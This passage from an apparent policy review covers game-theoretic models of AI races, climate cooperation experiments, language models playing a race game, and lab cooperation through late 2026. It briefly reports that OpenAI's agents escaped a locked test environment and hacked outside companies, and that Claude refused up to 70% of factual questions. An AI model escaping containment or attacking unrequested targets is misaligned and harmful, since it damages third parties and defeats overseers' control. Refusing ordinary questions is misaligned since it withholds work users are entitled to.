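Seeing a rival sooner usually helps in this model. In *Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh found a case where it does not. In that case, a lab that stops can never restart, and each lab learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If each lab trusts the other to be rational and sees a stop immediately, the race always ends once the danger is high enough, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. In their numerical example, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive.

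The result changes when each lab thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. In the example, even about an 8% chance that the rival would ever stop can be enough to justify stopping, because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. The labs can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows.

| Average delay before news arrives | What the labs can do |
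|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both can stop at an agreed moment, but neither will stop first |
| 1 | Neither way works and both race forever |
| 0.5 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

With a monitoring delay of 2.5, a lab that breaks the agreement to check whether its rival has stopped faces a long wait in a dangerous race. With a delay of 1, the wait is short enough that each lab would rather let the other stop first, but each would still learn of the other's stop too late to risk going first itself. With a delay of 0.5, a lab that stops can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would make possible again. This result assumes that stops are permanent. Labs that could resume after finding that the other had cheated would have less reason to wait and check.

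### Knowing how close a rival is

A much older result is less favourable to openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In its model, which the windfall research later built on, safety slows a team down. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety.

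Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capability. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether it needs to take a risk, so it takes less risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to this position in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

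When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety and strong ones are more careful. A weak team wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. If the teams are very hostile and capability matters a lot, a close race is more common than two weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If capability matters less and the teams are less hostile, public knowledge is safer.

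In this model the stronger performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a state tied with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of full safety. If the same sacrifice raises its chance by less, public information makes the race safer on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

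Decisiveness probably rises as a race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the bomb would take, and it spent accordingly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer early in a race, but private knowledge is safer in the final stages.

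They illustrate these effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Khrushchev tried to discourage the United States by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". But the US Air Force already believed that it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles against its own 40. Credible information might have prevented much of that race. In the race to launch a satellite, however, information sped up the competition. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

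These cases are suggestive at best. American planners in the missile race had false information as well as too little of it, and South Africa's small arsenal gave neither superpower much reason to race. But fear of an unseen rival can clearly drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

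These papers and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* disagree about openness mainly because their models let states and labs respond differently to what they learn. In the two older models, each side learns how strong its rival is, chooses a level of safety once, and cannot respond to what the other does, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can see each other speed up and retaliate, so the same openness makes cheating less attractive. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves expect information to play a different role where agreements are possible.

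Openness is therefore most likely to provoke rivals who are close together near the end of a race and have made no agreement. It is more likely to steady them when they are far apart, when luck still matters a great deal, or when each can respond to a broken promise. The effect also depends on what they reveal. A lab that publishes its best results shows its rivals how far they have to go. An inspector who reports only whether the lab is within an agreed limit reveals much less about its progress, but still tells rivals what they need to know to retaliate. Secrecy can also get in the way of the trust that an agreement requires, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

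### Learning by waiting

Waiting may be worth more when it lets a state learn to use a technology safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states, each with a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it can deploy without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and minus its enmity towards its rival if it loses. A disaster gives both states −1.

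In one example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version available has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can wait, deploying a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately.

A safety improvement can therefore backfire. By the draft's formulas, reducing the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%, even if the states settle on the safest equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. Improvements are certain to help only when states are already deploying their most powerful versions, which is more likely when enmity is high. The draft suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety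 results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work first on making a less powerful version safe.

It also reaches a different conclusion about close races. When enmity is high, a laggard with a fair chance of winning with its inferior technology will gamble on it. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the overall risk falls. A laggard too far behind to win even by gambling gives up, and the race is often safest then. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also found that players' position in the race affected how much risk they took.

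These results complicate the case for sharing knowledge. A leak can make a race more dangerous if it makes a hopeless laggard capable, but safer if it helps a capable laggard catch up with a hostile leader.

Firms can learn from their rivals' mistakes as well as from their own research. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this can lead firms to delay entering a market while others experiment. A first-mover advantage has the opposite effect and can lead to premature deployment, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

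### What verification would have to detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can verify that rivals are doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. The models above suggest that verification would have to detect a secret acceleration before the cheater had built a lasting lead. Counting the AI models on sale would miss the acceleration, because it would happen inside a lab or a government project.

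In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points out that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data. If an agreement limited only computing power, a state could still get more capability from the same chips by improving its algorithms. A lasting halt would therefore also have to restrict some research, and inspectors would have to check what researchers were doing. Scher lists 28 possible ways to do this, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of the code that labs use to train AI, and intelligence gathering. Some are not ready for use, and some may prove undesirable.

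Even checking the hardware is difficult. A data centre could report that it was serving customers when it was really training a new model. Inspectors would need to account for its computing power and find any hidden access built into the chips. They could check a reported computation by repeating it, but AI systems don't always produce exactly the same result twice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out options for dealing with each of these problems, and for protecting whistleblowers from governments that want to silence them.

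The cheater may also be a powerful state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, because the benefits of breaking an agreement could look very large. The paper covers how to detect violations, but not enforcement. An agreement needs both, because detection gives a state no reason to comply if it knows its rival will do nothing about a violation.

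Verification does not have to be perfect, at least early on. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, a 25% chance of catching each violation was enough when there was an 80% chance of another round. As the chance of another round falls towards 50%, the required chance of detection rises towards 100%. Below 50%, even catching every violation would not sustain the agreement, because a potential cheater would care too little about later rounds.

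## What people and AI models do in experiments with shared risk

The models discussed so far assume that players work out their payoffs correctly and act on them. Experimenters have tested this by having volunteers play such games for money, and in 2026 researchers had AI models play instead. The experiments that most closely resemble a shared catastrophe come from research on climate change.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

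*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six, gave each person €40 and set each group a joint target of €120. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group reached the target, the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and players kept whatever they had not paid in. If the group fell short, players had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money too.

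| Chance of losing the money | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

When the risk of loss is 90%, everyone does far better if all pay, yet half the groups failed. A player who expects the other five to pay €100 in total should add the last €20, because keeping €20 for certain is better than a 10% chance of keeping €40. A player who expects them to pay very little should pay nothing, since nobody can put in more than €40. This makes the game a six-player stag hunt. The groups differed only in the payoff from joint failure, *d* in the notation of the five conditions. Cooperation rose as *d* fell, but it was not reliable even when *d* was very low.

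Communication seems to help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a very similar game in which players could propose a group total and pledge their own share, but neither was binding. Nine groups out of ten reached the target. Groups that failed were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, the same average loss as a 90% chance of losing all of it. The pledges may therefore explain the higher success rate, though a certain loss may also frighten people more than a probable one. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, but genuine free riders ignored it.

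### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In Milinski's game the danger disappears at exactly €120, so a group with €118 can remove it with one more payment. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that how risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could contribute up to 20 poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges before choosing how many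 chips to contribute.

| Threshold | Loss to each player | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the damage did not reduce it. To reach the threshold of 150 chips, each player gives 15, the last five of which cost €5. If one player withholds those five while the others give their share, the group misses the threshold and the player suffers the full loss. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €5 saved, so not knowing the exact damage hardly affects the player's choice.

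If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 return, but pays €1. The chip is worth ten times as much to the whole group, or €2. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the €1 chips to the others, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. As in the earlier race between two labs, a large loss deters a player only to the extent that the player's own choice changes its probability.

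Pledges also became less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that missed it did so because one person in each gave far less. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and gave 77. Players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

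How exactly must players know the threshold? By the theory in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

*X* / (*k* − *b*)

*X* is each player's loss in a disaster, *k* is the cost of an expensive chip and *b* is what a chip returns to its buyer. Here that is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

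| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The figures in the top and bottom rows match those of the 2012 paper, so only the three middle rows add new evidence. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 to 20, as the formula predicts.

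According to the formula, the limit would still be 15.8 chips if every sum of money in the game were ten times larger. If only the loss grew, players could cooperate under more uncertainty, but the loss would have to reach €95 for them to cooperate when the range is 100 to 200. Neither paper tested larger losses.

Hurlstone and colleagues found a milder effect in their ten-round game. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, three groups in ten collected $120, compared with nine in ten when players knew the threshold was $120. Free riding may explain less of this shortfall, because with so wide a range a group maximises its average earnings by collecting about $107 and accepting a 56% chance of disaster. The groups collected $101 on average.

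In two further versions, players learned halfway through that the threshold lay in a narrower range. Seven of ten groups reached $120 when told it was between $108 and $132, while four of ten did when told it was between $84 and $156. With only ten groups in each version, this difference could be chance. Only two of the groups given the $108 to $132 range collected the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player $22.

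### Which strategies spread in a simulated race

The climate games have no winner, but *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race for a prize among 100 players, who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, starting safely and then copying their rival's previous move. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development, but a player who is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys its own gains.

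In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything players earn along the way. Han and colleagues count gains per round, so a player who finishes 1.5 times as fast earns 1.5 times as much. If winning a safe race alone is worth 1, the payoffs are roughly:

- both safe: 1/2 each
- one safe, one unsafe: 0 for the safe player and *s*(1 − *p*) for the unsafe one
- both unsafe: *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each

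Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when the risk, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safety spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the point above which a player equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe. With *s* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe strategies spread. In simulations, 81% of the population was unsafe at a risk of 75%, and almost nobody was at 90%.

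The results differ because the two risks require different levels of trust. Both produce a stag hunt, but for safety to be the better choice, a player needs to be 60% sure that its rival will be safe when the risk is 75%, and only about 18% sure when it is 90%. When players copy success and can't arrange to switch together, safety takes over only if the required level is below 50%.

The size of the prize appears in neither limit, so doubling it doesn't change which strategy spreads in a short race. But a larger prize can make a longer race behave like a short one, because the outcome depends on how the prize compares with the earnings along the way. When those earnings outweigh the prize, conditionally safe players do well even if outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, because they lose out only in the first round. In a short race, they lose the prize by falling behind in that round. More competitors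 also widen the range of risks in which unsafe strategies spread, since one unsafe player is enough to beat the safe ones in a group.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. The 2019 paper adds that announcing AGI as imminent might speed up the race. Its journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that belief in a race can make it real. Han and colleagues also warn against over-regulation, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones when the risk of disaster is below 33%. That warning depends on the disaster harming only the player who caused it. If bystanders suffered too, the case for allowing unsafe work would be weaker.

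### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a similar race, played in pairs by 340 volunteers. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. If only one player made the unsafe choice, that player earned 2.4 points in that round and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the proportion of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept their small earnings and faced no such risk.

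From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers detected no difference between the 60% and 90% conditions, although they had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. A player's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe choices.

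The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because, under the rules, even a high maximum barely deters a first unsafe choice. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win outright, and with a 90% maximum it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. The player can then expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. A player who is unsafe in every round against the same rival can expect only about 12, so a high maximum does deter constant unsafe choices.

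A player whose rival has started making unsafe choices then has a reason to follow. At a maximum of 60%, staying safe for nine rounds against a rival who is always unsafe earns about 5 points, while matching the rival earns about 27 on average. Players did tend to follow, and the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but mainly when both players had chosen the safe one in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that such associations do not show what caused each choice.

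### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in this race, each against copies of itself (two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic). The table compares five of them with people and with an evolutionary model of the same game. As in the simulations above, strategies in the evolutionary model spread by imitation.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
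|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Neither people nor these five AI models made the sudden switch that the evolutionary model predicts. Claude Opus 5 came closest, almost always making unsafe choices at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Over the first five rounds, it made unsafe choices 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5.

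GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54% over those rounds, almost the same as the human 56%, but the opponent's previous move was a much weaker predictor of its choices. The researchers tried to predict each next choice from five facts about the race, and that move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more among themselves. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

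Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than personal attitudes had on people. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let such a model advise on how fast to move, the wording of the instructions could largely determine its advice.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. Adding players also changed the payoffs, because more players shared the same earnings in each round. If everyone is safe, each player gains about 0.33 points a round in a three-player race, gains nothing with four players and loses 0.2 with five. Any difference between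 the races could therefore come from the payoffs instead of the number of rivals.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. That model was not one of the seven, so its errors are mainly a reason to be cautious about the method. Most of the seven were their makers' smaller and cheaper models, and more capable ones may play differently.

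### From volunteers to companies and states

Experimenters told their players the odds, but nobody can tell AI labs theirs. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both labs know exactly how far they can go before danger begins. If real labs know only that the limit lies somewhere in a wide range, the climate experiments suggest that fear of crossing it will restrain them much less than it does in the model.

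Governments could set a limit themselves, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. But slightly exceeding the cap would not cause a disaster, as falling one chip short of the 150-chip threshold does in the experiment, so the agreement would need its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join.

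Contributions in the climate games add up, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little. If a single careless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, its rivals cannot make up for it by being careful. However, an agreement between two or three leading labs would have fewer members who could break a promise than a group of ten.

In the race experiments, a setback harms only the winner. None of these experiments combines a race with a catastrophe that harms everyone, so they cannot settle the disagreement between Tan and the RAND model.

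The players were also more equal than real competitors are. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three "poor" players pay the maximum for three rounds while three "rich" ones paid nothing. The rich then continued to pay much less. Groups avoided disaster far more often when players could make pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. A leading lab or state might likewise have to accept a larger share of the sacrifice.

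A prize of £2 is tiny compared with what a lab or a state could win, and none of these experiments with people compared small stakes with large ones. The result most likely to carry over to labs and states is that players tend to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, since similar behaviour appears in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But the volunteers were anonymous, had two minutes to respond and had nobody to consult. A lab's managers, investors and safety staff may slow its response or demand a faster one, and the lab can sign a contract or admit an inspector before the race begins.

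## How AI companies cooperate while competing

Much of the cooperation between AI labs so far has not needed contracts or outside inspectors, though both could change how labs respond to each other. Labs have signed joint statements, published safety research, exchanged warnings and tested each other's models. In 2026 the heads of the largest labs also called for slower development, which would require them to give up far more than these earlier steps did.

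### Statements, research and warnings

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement did not commit them to any specific action.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, goes further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants and describes promises of internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Keeping these promises could hurt the companies, since an audit can uncover something a company would rather hide. The promises are voluntary, though the White House is considering giving them legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating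 ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Labs usually give up only some staff time and a small advantage when they share safety research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, urged developers to preserve people's ability to check a model's written reasoning. Labs could give up more by following this advice than they did by writing the paper, because they might have to reject a training method that improved a model but made its reasoning harder to follow.

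AI companies exchange warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but xAI and the Chinese labs are not members. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attacks on them and worrying capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that very few details of how this works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether members share everything they should. The Forum also supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund, which began with a little over $10 million, a tiny fraction of what its members spend on AI.

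Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting the models' answers. All three lose from such copying, so each gains by warning the others. A lab has less reason to report that its own new model can help design a pathogen, since doing so would embarrass the lab and reveal its progress to rivals.

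### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests and accepted that a competitor would publicise its faults. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

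The two companies were still competing for customers. *Wired* reported that same August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service but had said it would still allow access for safety testing. Business researchers recommend a similar separation between joint work and commercial disputes in coopetition, where rivals cooperate while competing.

The exercise covered only models that had already been released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have feared that testing unreleased models would bring more regulatory scrutiny. They probably also wanted to protect trade secrets. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful for an agreement on the pace of AI development, because they could show that a rival was speeding up before it had built a lead.

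### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. Keeping this promise would require a greater sacrifice than any test. Felstead still described it as a current commitment in March 2026. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger but doesn't explain how to estimate that chance.

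OpenAI has kept competing. In September 2026, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game" in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise to give way, which applies only if another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A lab that believes it is level with its rivals, or soon will be, never has to act on such a promise. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when giving way would reduce the danger most.

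Later promises mostly work in the opposite direction. They allow a company to be less careful if its rivals are.

| Policy | What the company promises | How rivals can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024 version | Stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous | Anthropic might lower them if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards |
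| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Protective measures for models with critical capabilities | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Safeguards before it releases a high-risk model | OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic's reason was that its models would add little to the danger once a rival had created it. The two tenants in the flammable house reason the same way. This reasoning is sound if one careless lab is enough to cause the disaster, but it fails if each careless lab adds its own risk.

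Such clauses might discourage a lab from cutting corners first, because it would know that the others could follow and erase its advantage. But they could also let several labs relax their safeguards after one careless release. Each lab decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a strong commercial incentive to decide that they are not. OpenAI limits this risk somewhat by promising to confirm that the danger has changed, announce any adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

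Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, made a stronger promise, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, at about the time when it might have had to keep it. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (*Time*, 2026) reported that the new policy promised a delay only if the company's leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leaders said that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors kept going.

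### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher figure a day later, and Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 on 2 August. The figures probably differ because more people signed after the first day.

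The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI itself endorsed the letter's aim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Even so, the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which did not require any lab to slow down at the time.

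Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the OpenAI incident had shown a large group of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet.

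He said he had not supported the idea in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this whether or not its rivals did.
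- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The first step is useful partly because it makes the second possible, since evaluators inside a lab could reveal a secret acceleration, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. If only one lab admits evaluators, it gives up some privacy but doesn't have to slow down.

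Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day that AI development needed to slow down, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that this took nine hours. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia sells chips to the competing labs, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

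In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control of the pace. He still opposed a complete pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

This time he also announced what Anthropic was doing by itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the measures:

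- The company postponed the main training run for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It was moving more than 100 staff from work on capabilities to work on safety and security.
- It would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.

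Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that caution may hurt a leading lab less than its competitors fear, at least when the delay is short.

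The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference fits the theory, because a lab that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a rule for everyone leaves the labs in roughly the same relative positions. If a lab trains a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of that cycle and a 90-day wait nearly all of it. The lab could still use its older models for research in the meantime, so even the longer wait would only slow the process.

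OpenAI said in response to the employees' letter that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on tools for pacing AI development, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not commit to slowing down. Constantin points out that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's recent leap one day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on self-improvement. Eleven weeks after the four leaders agreed on a slower pace, the labs had announced no common limit.

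In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only a fraction of what a shared limit would, even if that lab almost stops its capability research. Anthropic has held back much less than that. Its measures may matter more for showing rivals that it means what it says than for their direct effect.

Amodei also expects example to work through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Competition for staff thus encourages safety, since a careful lab attracts people its rivals want to hire. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's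 example therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to match its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

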